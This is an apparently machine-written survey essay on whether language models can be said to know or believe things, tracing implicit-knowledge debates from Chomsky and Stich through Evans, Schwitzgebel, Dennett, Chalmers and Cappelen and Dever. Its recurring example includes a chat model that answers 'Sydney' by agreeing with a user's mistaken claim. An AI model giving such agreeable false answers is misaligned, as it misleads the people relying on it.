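# Attributing implicit knowledge to language models from what they say and do

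## Implicit knowledge in linguistics and the question about language models

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot state. A native speaker of English notices at once that something is wrong with "That cats is eating the mouse", and can usually correct it, without being able to state the system of rules it breaks. Many philosophers call this "tacit knowledge". *Knowledge, Implicit vs Explicit*, an article on how the science of mind uses the distinction, defines explicit knowledge as what a person can become conscious of and put into words when suitably prompted, and implicit knowledge as what no prompting will elicit.

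The notion of implicit knowledge developed in arguments about human speakers and is now used in arguments about language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These programs answer questions correctly, give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and correct users who have a fact wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this behaviour alone justifies saying that a model knows, believes or understands anything.

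The dispute is hard to settle because a model can answer wrongly for reasons other than ignorance. Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, and current models nearly always get this right, so the mistake needs explaining. The model may lack the fact. But an operator may have told it to write as a schoolchild who is bad at geography, or it may be agreeing with a user who said earlier that Sydney is the capital. It may also have misread the question, which came at the end of a list asking for each country's largest city. The answer is a sign of ignorance only in the first case. Anything other than knowledge that affects an answer is a non-epistemic factor. Examples include honesty, willingness to answer, an assigned role and the form of the question.

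What an investigator can observe of the model from outside is its output: the text it produces and, where the developer makes them available, the probabilities it gives to words. Multiplying the probability of each word, given the words before it, yields the string probability of a whole sequence:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

An investigator can compare the probability a model assigns to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with the probability it assigns to the same sentence ending in "Sydney", without asking the model anything. This comparison is most natural with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users. Investigators with access to a model's internal activity can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from that activity, such as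 whether a statement is true. There is dispute over whether a probe's reading should count for more than the model's output.

The investigator could also ask again in a fresh conversation, with no role and no hints. This would test for a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, which is present even when those conditions don't hold. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody drops it. If someone packs the glass in foam, it is still fragile but survives a fall. Philosophers call a disposition masked when it is present but something else prevents it from showing. The chat model that agreed with its user may likewise have a disposition to answer "Canberra" that the user's remark masked.

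Belief and knowledge are harder to define without taking sides. To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true, and much of the argument over language models is about what that involves. Most philosophers hold that knowing something also requires being right about it, and not merely by luck.

### Chomsky's claim and Stich's test

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a natural language knows its grammar. He also claimed that speakers know from birth a universal grammar, the principles common to all human languages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, philosophers were mostly interested in the claim about innate knowledge, since it seemed to revive a doctrine of seventeenth-century rationalism. His first claim matters more for language models. Linguists state grammatical rules in abstract, technical concepts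 that ordinary speakers do not have, yet Chomsky held that ordinary speakers know those rules.

He called this knowledge competence. Competence is the knowledge or capacity underlying a task, and performance is what someone actually does on a given occasion, which memory, fatigue and circumstance also affect. Linguists often illustrate the difference with "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed", which hardly anyone understands on a first hearing. Linguists who accept the distinction say that English grammar permits the sentence but that it overloads the hearer's working memory. Critics have complained that performance becomes a wastebasket for anything that a theory of competence fails to predict. The same complaint applies to language models, because a defender of the model that answered "Sydney" could blame every wrong answer on performance. That explanation is credible only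 if there is independent evidence of an interfering factor, such as an instruction to play a role, which an investigator can remove to see whether the answer changes.

Chomsky illustrated tacit knowledge with the sentence "I had a book stolen," which has three readings: someone stole a book from me, I hired someone to steal a book, or I had almost succeeded in stealing a book myself. Most people notice only one reading until someone supplies a fuller sentence for each of the others. Chomsky thought these fuller sentences bring out an intuition the hearer already had, rather than adding new information about English. He took that intuition to be part of the speaker's tacit knowledge.

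The idea is older than linguistics. In *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, Slezak defends Chomsky against his philosophical critics and finds the same conception in Descartes. Descartes proposed that the mind judges an object's distance by an implicit calculation from the separation and direction of the two eyes. Surveyors make the same calculation when they sight an inaccessible place from two stations, but the perceiver is aware only of how far away the object looks, not of any trigonometry.

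In *What Every Speaker Knows*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1971) argued that there is nothing, or at least nothing interesting, that every speaker knows. He distinguished the universal principles, the rules of the speaker's own language, and facts about particular sentences (such as that "Flying planes can be dangerous" is ambiguous), and he denied that speakers as such know any of them. He compared each supposed case of knowledge with ordinary ones. Where the differences were large, he asked whether calling it knowledge would explain anything that otherwise stays unexplained.

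He gave a rough test for ordinary knowledge. A person who knows that *p* has usually thought about it or been aware of it at some time. When asked, the person will assert that *p*, "if inclined to be truthful and otherwise psychologically normal". The most basic condition is that the person can understand some statement that expresses what they know. Speakers' relation to the rules of grammar fits all three conditions poorly. Speakers have never been conscious of the rules and do not recognise a correct one when a linguist shows it to them, and some fluent speakers could never be taught to understand one.

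Stich says little about the quoted clause, but his test needs it. If knowing something meant asserting it whenever asked, liars would not know the things they lie about. The clause therefore excludes cases in which a person knows the answer but something other than ignorance keeps them from giving it. These other influences are the non-epistemic factors, and Stich already allowed for them in a test he wrote for human beings. We can't use the test to interpret the answer "Sydney" until we have established that the model was set to answer truthfully and that nothing else was distorting the reply. The second half of the clause is harder to apply to language models. There is a fair amount of agreement about what a psychologically normal person is like, but it is much less clear whether a chat model that goes along with its user's mistake is in an abnormal state or its usual one.

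The test also works in only one direction. We can expect someone who knows that *p* to assert it under the right conditions, but we can't conclude that someone who asserts *p* knows it, since a lucky guesser or an actor reading a script will assert it just as firmly.

Stich argued against Chomsky by comparing speakers to projectiles. A theory of trajectories describes how a cannonball is disposed to fly, given its initial speed and angle. One could add that the cannonball has implicit knowledge of the theory, but this would explain nothing more, and no observation would count for or against it, so it is sensible to reject it. Stich thought the same was true of implicit knowledge of grammar. A theory can correctly describe something that doesn't know the theory, as a theory of growth describes the body of a child who has never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the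 same point with a cyclist, who doesn't need to know the equations that correctly describe how she keeps her balance round a corner. On this view, anyone who says that speakers know their grammar has to show what the word "know" adds.

Stich's case is hardest to make for particular sentences. Speakers can tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, and it is natural to suppose that they can do this because they know which are which. He answered with the example of a Bedouin who knows the way from an oasis to a village, along a route that turns thirty degrees north by northwest at a dry riverbed. The man makes the turn every time, but if he knows nothing of compass points or angles, Stich found it tempting to deny that he knows he must turn thirty degrees north by northwest. Someone may reply that the man does know he must turn *this* way, and that a speaker likewise knows that this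 string is like those others. Stich called the reply a strong one and granted most of it, but he disputed when the speaker acquires the knowledge. In his view, speakers acquire only the capacity to find out in childhood, and they learn that a sentence is ambiguous when they hear it, much as they learn what a wine tastes like by tasting it. He admitted that his conviction here went well beyond his arguments. The best of them is that a judgement of grammaticality, like a report of how something looks, needs no further evidence, whereas a long-held belief does.

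Stich's alternative, that the answer is worked out on the spot, suits grammar better than it suits facts such as capital cities. A person who hears a new sentence can judge it from the sentence itself. But nothing in the question "What is the capital of Australia?" supplies the word "Canberra", so a model that reliably answers it correctly must have kept something from its training. Whether what it kept is a belief is a separate question.

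### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Stich's opponents needed something that only the speaker's knowledge could explain. Several candidates were on offer.

The first came from language learning. On one view, which the philosopher W. V. Quine seems to have shared, a small child works like a field linguist in an unfamiliar village, forming hypotheses about what words mean and revising them when they fail. Someone who tests a hypothesis about noun phrases must have the concept of a noun phrase, and must know the result at the end. Not everyone accepts this view, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if it is right, it explains how people learn a language, not how they use it. The knowledge might be like training wheels, needed at first and then discarded. The objection is also relevant to language models, because describing what a model's training procedure did is not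 the same as describing how the model produces its answers.

Quine also supplied the best-known example in this literature. He supposes that two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that draws on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, determine exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English by the first grammar, the boys at another learn it by the second, and all of them end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each grammar guides the behaviour of only half of them, because a rule guides behaviour only if it is among the causes of that behaviour.

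One can argue from this distinction that speakers know their grammar. The philosopher John Searle popularized the view that speaking a language, like playing chess, is following rules. To follow a rule and not just act in accordance with it, a person must act as they do partly because of the rule. The rule can be a cause, the argument continues, only if the person knows it or somehow has it in mind. As the philosopher Jay Rosenberg put it, a pigeon conditioned to peck a key has learned an activity but has not learned to behave according to a rule.

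The last step is the weak one, and the example of the schoolboys does not support it. We know which grammar guides which boy because we know which school he went to, and presumably he could recite some of what he learned there. Native speakers went to no such school. A rule might shape their speech by being built into the machinery, as a thermostat's wiring makes it switch on below nineteen degrees although it knows nothing about temperature. The example also raises a problem for anyone who starts from behaviour, because all the boys sound alike and no amount of listening would reveal which grammar was guiding which of them. Someone who has only a language model's output is in the listener's position, and also has no record of teaching to consult, because nobody taught the model one grammar rather than another.

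In 1969, Thomas Nagel looked for the missing evidence in the speaker's own reaction. He took psychoanalysis as his model. An analyst can't ascribe an unconscious belief to a patient just because it would explain the patient's behaviour. The patient must also be able to eventually acknowledge the belief "from the inside", without inferring it from his own conduct. Nagel thought that speakers often have the same experience when someone formulates a rule of grammar they have obeyed for years, and that if they recognise the rule as something they knew all along, they did know it.

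Stich agreed with Nagel that this recognition had to be shown, but denied that it happens. He wrote that nobody who has studied the rules of a modern generative grammar feels it. Speakers can check a rule only by laboriously working out what it implies about particular sentences and comparing the results with their intuitions, as linguists do. Stich is surely right about the technical rules, although Nagel may have a point about simple ones. Recognising a rule is also different from using it. A cyclist may know a great deal about how his bicycle works without using any of that knowledge in a race.

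Nagel's criterion is odd when applied to a chat model. A model shown a rule of grammar may well reply that the rule is correct and that it follows the rule. But Nagel excluded acknowledgements based on observing one's own behaviour, and we would also want to exclude those based on having read about grammar or on a habit of agreeing. We cannot tell from the reply alone what the model's acknowledgement is based on.

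Jerry Fodor's argument is the closest to present concerns because it involves a machine. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor 1968) begins with a deliberately silly account of how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library of instruction books. He takes down the one on shoelaces, reads that the left free end goes in the left hand, and pushes a button marked with those words, which moves wheels and levers until the hand closes on the lace. He does the same for each instruction until he reads the word "end". For Fodor, the explanation lies in the instructions, and the little man is only a temporary placeholder for mental faculties that nobody could yet describe. Stich and Nichols name the paper as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this strategy, which explains what an agent can do by appeal to a theory that the agent cannot consciously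 consult.

Few people can state the instructions they follow to tie their shoes, let alone to speak, so Fodor needed a reason to say that they know them. Let X be something that an organism can do but cannot explain how to do, and let S be a sequence of operations that, if spelled out, would answer the question "How do you X?" Fodor proposed that if an optimal simulation of the organism does X by running through S, then the organism tacitly knows the answer, and S is a statement of what it knows. He justified this inference from a machine to a person by the ordinary scientific rule that like effects have like causes. Since the machine and the person produce the same kind of behaviour, and we know how the machine does it, we may infer that the person does it in the same way.

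Stich's objection was narrow: rules of grammar classify sentences but do not tell anyone how to recognise or produce them. Indefinitely many procedures would recognise exactly the sentences that a given grammar allows, and some of them never refer to the grammar's rules. If Fodor is right, then, speakers tacitly know some procedure, but this does not establish Chomsky's claim that they know the grammar. Stich could also have made a broader objection from Quine's schoolboys, a case in which different causes produce the same effects. Fodor's argument needs the word "optimal" to rule out every simulation that produces the same behaviour in a different way, and matching the behaviour is not enough to do that.

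With language models the inference would have to run the other way, from people to a machine. People who discuss Australia's capital sensibly know what it is, and a model discusses it just as sensibly, so by the principle that like effects have like causes, the model knows too. But Fodor could start from a machine whose program somebody had written and could read. A language model's relevant program is a vast set of numbers produced by training, and nobody has read it in the way Fodor's argument requires. We don't have a list of instructions for people either. Both causes are therefore obscure, and the principle has to be applied on the basis of behaviour alone.

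### Beliefs serve many projects

A more practical reason for crediting people with knowledge of their language is that it is hard to make sense of what they do without it. The philosopher Ernest LePore gives the example of Cinderella, who wants to be home by midnight and starts to run when Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" To explain why she runs when she does, we have to suppose she believes that Arabella spoke those words, that Arabella is telling the truth, and that the words mean that it is almost midnight. If Cinderella knew no English, she could still have the first two beliefs, but she would not start to run.

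On this argument, she has beliefs about what whole sentences mean. A second argument concerns beliefs about their parts. Speakers understand a practically unlimited number of sentences they have never met. Many have thought the best explanation is that speakers derive the meaning of a new sentence from what they already believe about its words and how the sentence combines them. If so, speakers have beliefs matching the axioms of a theory of meaning, the basic statements from which the theory derives what each sentence means.

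Gareth Evans argued in 1981 that whatever speakers have at this level is not belief, because a belief is essentially "at the service of many distinct projects", and other beliefs affect its role in each of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this condition with a pot of poisoned soup. Susie, who believes that the soup contains cyanide, may refuse to eat it, stop her friends from eating it, or serve it to her enemies. If she also believes that a little cyanide every day for a month brings immunity, and wants to be immune, she may take a spoonful each day. A laboratory rat that has once been sick from the soup simply avoids it. Saying that the rat believes the soup is poisoned adds nothing to the fact that it was ill and now keeps away.

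A variation on the case suggests that the difference is one of degree to begin with. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) imagined a rat that moves some of the poison to a rival's feeding place, keeps its young away from the poison, and puts a little in the experimenter's tea. Wright thought that with such a rat we would begin to feel some need to talk seriously of beliefs.

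The supposed belief that a certain name refers to John only helps the speaker work out what sentences containing the name mean. Wright asked what desire it combines with to produce this result, and how the speaker would use it differently if that desire changed. He could find no answer, which he thought left the axioms worse off than the rat, since we can at least imagine how a rat might do better. Evans concluded that tacit knowledge of a language shows itself only in speaking and understanding. The state is "inferentially insulated" from the rest of the subject's thoughts, and the subject need not have the concepts a theorist uses to describe it.

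One might object that plenty of ordinary knowledge has few uses, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, John Campbell's example. Wright replied that Evans's test is whether behaviour shifts as the person's other beliefs and desires shift, not how many projects the knowledge serves. Someone who knows the plot can tell it truthfully, lie about it, keep quiet or deny it sarcastically, depending on what they want.

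This reply changes the significance of Stich's clause about truthfulness. The possibility of lying makes it harder to infer knowledge from answers, but on Evans's condition it is close to being a mark of belief. A state that its owner can conceal or use to deceive is a better candidate for belief than one that always comes out in the same way. A chat model that answers "Canberra" to a straight question, names Sydney when it plays the bad pupil, and offers Sydney as the tempting wrong option when it writes a quiz seems to behave more like Susie than like the rat. But the desire is missing, or at least unclear, because Evans's condition concerns how a belief interacts with its owner's wants, and the model's projects, unlike Susie's, come from whoever is giving it instructions.

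Evans denied that speakers believe the axioms, but he kept the phrase "tacit knowledge" and gave it another meaning. He used a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence and so has a hundred axioms. Another has twenty-one: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one saying that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to what the name refers to. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences, so a speaker's understanding of them fits both equally, as with Quine's two grammars. Evans proposed that to know the second theory tacitly is to have twenty dispositions, one for each word. By a disposition he meant a "full-blooded" one, an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The speaker uses two of these states to understand any one sentence, and each state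 is used for ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the first theory would require a hundred separate states, one for each sentence.

This makes the choice between the theories a matter of evidence. It favours the word-by-word theory if a speaker who has learned some sentences then understands untaught ones made of the same words, or if illness or forgetting makes a speaker stop understanding several sentences at once, all sharing a word. Evans thought a complete account of the speaker's nervous system would decide the matter. Martin Davies later tightened the requirement on the underlying causes.

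Wright objected that the evidence supports only a claim about which causes the hundred abilities share. One could keep the plain list of a hundred meanings, add that a single state of the nervous system is involved in every sentence containing a given name, and say nothing about anyone knowing what the name refers to. He also noticed that Evans has twenty states for twenty-one axioms, because the rule for combining words has no state of its own. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, grants that this literature has found good ways to narrow down which theory matches a speaker, but thinks it has made little progress beyond its starting point. He argues that the speaker need have no conception of what the theory says, and that the states have nothing to do with reasons or justification. He concludes that tacit knowledge in this sense "isn't any form of knowledge".

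That conclusion seems right about Evans's dispositions if knowledge has to be something a person can reason with. Evans's evidence is still useful because it goes beyond what the subject says on any one occasion. Patterns in which abilities are acquired and lost together are behavioural, but they are evidence against some accounts of what underlies the behaviour. Quine's example gives the listener no such evidence because it describes only how the boys sound once they have learned English.

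### Manifestation and skill

Michael Dummett wanted to treat implicit knowledge as real knowledge. He held that speakers implicitly know what a theory of meaning states and use it in understanding, and Wright thought Evans's argument was probably decisive against this view. But a condition Dummett had placed on such claims outlasted the dispute. *Knowledge of the meaning-theory* (Weiss, 2002) explains that, for Dummett, we have to justify attributing knowledge of meaning to speakers by explaining how they manifest it in what they do.

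Most people who argue about language models from their behaviour accept something like this demand. It is a requirement on attributing knowledge, but it does not tell us when we have attributed enough. Every flight of Stich's cannonball fits the theory of trajectories, yet nobody thinks the cannonball knows the theory. Dummett needed a reason to say that speakers have knowledge, and the knowledge he had in mind was neither theoretical, nor merely practical, nor unconscious in Chomsky's sense. *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* reconstructs his case from three arguments, concerning rationality, a dilemma and communicability. It objects that his account of how such knowledge could serve as a rule confuses knowing a theory of meaning with knowing a set of grammars.

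Dummett was dissatisfied with his early formulations. The philosopher Heck reports that Dummett strongly criticized the notion of a practical ability, central to one of his earlier papers, in "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?" and that the notion does not appear in his later work. Heck also agrees with John McDowell that Dummett never found a position that does justice to the rationality of speech, the fact that people say what they say for reasons. Philosophers are still working on the problem. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman defends the view that speakers have knowledge of meaning that they can use in reasoning. Waights Hickman calls this knowledge "implicit rather than tacit", a distinction that other writers ignore.

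A simpler reply to Chomsky is that knowing a language is a skill. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case (Sophie knows that Paris is the capital of France) from knowing how to do something (Sophie knows how to swim). Sophie can swim without having in mind any of the true statements that describe her swimming, such as how often she kicks in a minute. Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt have both said that competence in a language is likewise an ability, which a grammar describes from outside. Stich held much the same view, since he never disputed that speakers of English know how to speak it. The usual argument for treating competence as an ability is a regress. If understanding a language consisted in knowing certain statements, and knowing those statements required understanding the language they were framed in, then understanding would presuppose itself.

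Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that all knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are right, calling a speaker's knowledge of grammar a skill still attributes knowledge-that to the speaker. Devitt holds that speakers are "largely ignorant of their language". Slezak, defending Chomsky, answers that Devitt is attacking a view Chomsky repudiates, that speakers stand to the rules of grammar as they stand to ordinary things they believe. On this reading, Chomsky offers a formal model of a computation, like Descartes's geometry of the two eyes. If so, Chomsky never used "know" in the sense Stich was testing for, and a good part of the quarrel was about the word. Someone who says that a language model knows English grammar ought to say whether they mean that it believes the rules or that the rules formally model its computation.

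The skill view is an attractive account of grammar in language models. A model knows how to produce well-formed English, or at least reliably does so, and we need not credit it with any rules. The view helps much less with facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Calling the ability to answer questions about capitals a skill renames the behaviour without settling whether the model knows the fact.

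The older arguments about implicit knowledge are harder to apply to language models than they seem. With people, the doubtful cases were rules that they cannot state. Being able to state something counted strongly in favour of knowing it, and nobody doubted that speakers of English have beliefs about other matters. Neither can be taken for granted with a language model. When a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it states the fact correctly, but the statement is part of the behaviour whose significance is in question. The reasoning that philosophers developed for rules speakers cannot state therefore has to be extended to a model's explicit statements.

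There are currently three answers. Some hold that a model knows or believes something if it behaves in the right way over a wide enough range of conditions, because there is nothing more to knowing or believing. Others hold that the right behaviour must also come from the right internal structure, so outputs alone are not enough to establish that a model knows or believes something. A third group denies that a model's outputs, however accurate, express any knowledge of its own.

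## The view that the right behaviour is enough

People usually ask what someone believes because they want to know how that person will act and react. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of a friend who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. Anyone choosing her a birthday present wants to know what she would say about a pair, how she would feel on unwrapping it and what she might conclude about the giver, not how her brain stores the opinion. Schwitzgebel argues that if this is why we talk about beliefs, a theory of belief should track how people would act and react.

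The way we find out what people know also supports this view. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the claim that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider how to find out whether a woman called Nora speaks Mandarin. We would get some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without first settling on a theory of understanding or looking inside her head. Teachers likewise set examinations on the assumption that pupils who answer correctly know the material. Anyone who accepts such evidence about people but rejects it about language models needs a reason for treating them differently.

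Some defenders of this view hold that belief consists in the right pattern of behaviour, while Cappelen and Dever say only that behaviour is strong evidence of belief. The two claims differ over whether a machine could behave exactly like a believer and yet believe nothing. The first rules this out and the second allows it, though the mere possibility gives us no reason to suspect that we have met such a machine.

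### Dispositions and belief*

Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, holds that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of extraverts. Something in the brain produces those dispositions, but a person with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

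The pattern allows for exceptions. Someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous may keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings, and may even wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to wear them for that reason as part of having the belief.

To show that internal structure doesn't matter, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose insides differ from ours as much as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it believes they are hideous. A creature with our internal architecture and none of these tendencies would not seem to have the belief, provided it wasn't pretending. The example is persuasive, but Schwitzgebel also stipulates that the alien's conscious reactions match those of a human who dislikes dungarees. The example therefore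 suggests that architecture is irrelevant, not that outward behaviour is enough.

Schwitzgebel does not think behaviour is enough for belief in the full sense. Besides behavioural dispositions, his pattern includes phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences such as surprise or revulsion. It also includes cognitive dispositions, such as the tendency to draw a conclusion or form an intention. He thinks we can ultimately explain the cognitive ones in terms of behaviour and experience, but experience remains part of the pattern. A system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case, a believer in some respects and not in others.

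Other dispositionalists leave experience out of their account of belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this position narrow dispositionalism, name Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus as its defenders, and call Schwitzgebel's position wide. They find the narrow version more plausible, and argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. That seems right, though someone on Schwitzgebel's side could reply that we would be assuming consciousness without noticing it.

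For language models Schwitzgebel suggests setting the question of consciousness aside. He introduces the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for a state that involves only behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that we can describe through behaviour. A model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it roughly meets these conditions:

- It consistently outputs "Canberra", or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly.
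- It often does the same when the fact bears on something else it is writing, such as directions to the federal parliament.
- It rarely outputs a denial, a profession of ignorance, or the denial of something that plainly follows.
- When the fact and its other beliefs* together imply something relevant to the text it is producing, it commonly outputs the implication or enters a state that makes it easier to output later.
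- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence that the fact is false.

Schwitzgebel informally tested GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. When he suggested that the capital of France was Nice, it insisted that it was Paris. It also used that fact to recommend places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. The recommendations matter more than the correction, because a program that repeated "Paris is the capital of France" whatever anyone typed would also stick to Paris, but it couldn't help plan a holiday.

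Models did much worse on less familiar facts. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally gave the correct answer, cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to attribute any belief* about this to such a model, but that its responses about Paris were probably good enough. Models have improved a lot since then, so leading ones may no longer make this mistake. Checking fact by fact is still useful, because a model can have a belief* about one subject but respond inconsistently about another.

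A good test of his last condition has to include both a case where the model should keep its answer and one where it should change it, because a model that never changes its answer is as unresponsive to evidence as one that always does. A user who insists that the answer is Nice has given the model hardly any evidence, so it should keep its answer. A credible report that the French government had moved would be a reason to change it.

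Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, because it is awkward to pronounce and because saying that machines "know" things is too convenient to give up. He thinks the word "believe" would then have changed its meaning, so dropping the asterisk wouldn't show that machines had believed things all along.

### Dennett, Davidson and Chalmers on interpretation

Behaviour shows what a person believes only in combination with what they want. A man who stays outside in a downpour may not have noticed the rain, or he may like getting wet. In Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. An observer who knows neither the man's beliefs nor his desires has to work out both together.

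Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett called his method of interpretation the intentional stance. The interpreter treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

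Dennett defended the method with a story about a Martian who can predict human movements by calculating the path of every particle. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human observer predicts that two people will soon arrive by car with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an immense calculation, and cannot see how the human managed it. Dennett concludes, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that human affairs contain patterns that hold despite a great deal of physical variation, and that we describe these patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires. For example, the prediction would still come true if the husband took another road or bought a different wine.

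Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The listener cannot tell what the speaker means without knowing what the speaker believes, and the speaker's words are the main evidence for those beliefs. Davidson therefore thought the listener had to develop a theory of meaning and a theory of belief at the same time. The listener can start only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, and Davidson held that someone can be wrong about some things only by being right about many others. He also thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. We skip most of this work with a language model because it writes in languages we already read, but in doing so we assume that its words mean what ours do.

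Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both approaches to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way of making plans. In Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, one agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans. Little besides that goal connects the many conversations it had that day. The example is stronger than most conversations with a chatbot because the agent had a lasting goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats lasting goals as the crucial point for language models, and asks whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. It finds that the behaviour of models in games suggests such goals but is not decisive.

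As Schwitzgebel points out, defenders of interpretationism have to accept that a creature carved from solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who believes this. Such a creature is presumably physically impossible, but many people would say that even if it existed, it would believe nothing.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we can understand the models we talk to as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. To quasi-believe something is to be "behaviorally interpretable as believing" it, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers reports that most philosophers deny that being interpretable in this way is sufficient for belief. He uses the idea only to define a new term, without endorsing it as an account of belief,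 so arguing that real belief requires more does not refute his definition.

The definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is ever a belief, and whether a system that has one is conscious or has any mental states. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", and accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. In the summary of a lecture at Lehigh University, Chalmers says that language models are "at least" quasi-agents, which allows that they may be more. The definition also doesn't specify which schemes of interpretation are appropriate, so much of the disagreement about particular models could return as disagreement about which scheme to use.

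A quasi-belief can still be useful for prediction. If a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, a programmer can expect it to call Linux libraries. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) argues that the definition is too weak, because under it even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks back into questions, could quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon also objects that an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and that a state so easily reversed is a prediction tied to its context rather than a psychological state.

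The villain example is a weaker objection than it seems. Human actors also say things they don't believe, and a good interpreter considers the whole record, including the instruction to act and what the actor says after the performance. If a model gives one answer before the role, another during it and the first again afterwards, the simplest interpretation is that its quasi-belief stayed the same and the role masked it. Congdon's objection is stronger if the model has no stable answer to return to and gives a new one whenever the wording changes. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs in the areas where they are inconsistent, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many.

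### Cappelen and Dever's argument from answers

Cappelen and Dever want to establish belief itself. The part of their argument that concerns knowledge and belief is short:

1. A chatbot such as ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. If something can be relied on to answer many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows things about that subject.
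3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So the chatbot knows and believes things.

They extend the argument to intentions, goals and reasoning, and conclude that these systems are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They present the links between the steps as reasonable inferences from evidence, and deny being functionalists, who hold that a mental state consists in the role it plays in producing behaviour and other states. They compare the case to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but it is still reasonable to suspect him. Similarly, they argue that their inferences remain reasonable even though we can imagine machines that behave like us without having minds, such as the philosopher Ned Block's machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table.

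Cappelen and Dever defend the second step with the example of Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital. Adam readily infers from a friend's answers that she knows about French film, so he seems to apply a special standard to Claude. They add that if he is right, Claude's continued success looks like an unexplained fluke, and he has no basis for relying on its next answer.

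The charge of special treatment is fair, but the point about flukes is not convincing. An almanac gives the right capital for every country it lists. Its success is reliable and easy to explain, yet nobody thinks it knows any geography. A model, unlike an almanac, can handle questions nobody anticipated and combine one fact with others. The inference to knowledge rests much more on that flexibility than on consistently right answers.

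The third step has broad support among philosophers. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) also infers belief from knowledge, because it takes knowledge to be just belief that is true and especially well supported. It adds that believing requires the right sort of internal state, and that carrying information is not enough. If so, the argument works only if "knows" means the same thing in both steps. We may call a model knowledgeable because it reliably supplies information, but knowledge in that undemanding sense doesn't imply that the model has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive, arguing that everyday practice gives us provisional grounds for attributing knowledge and belief to language models, provided that we understand both undemandingly. It advises more caution about consciousness.

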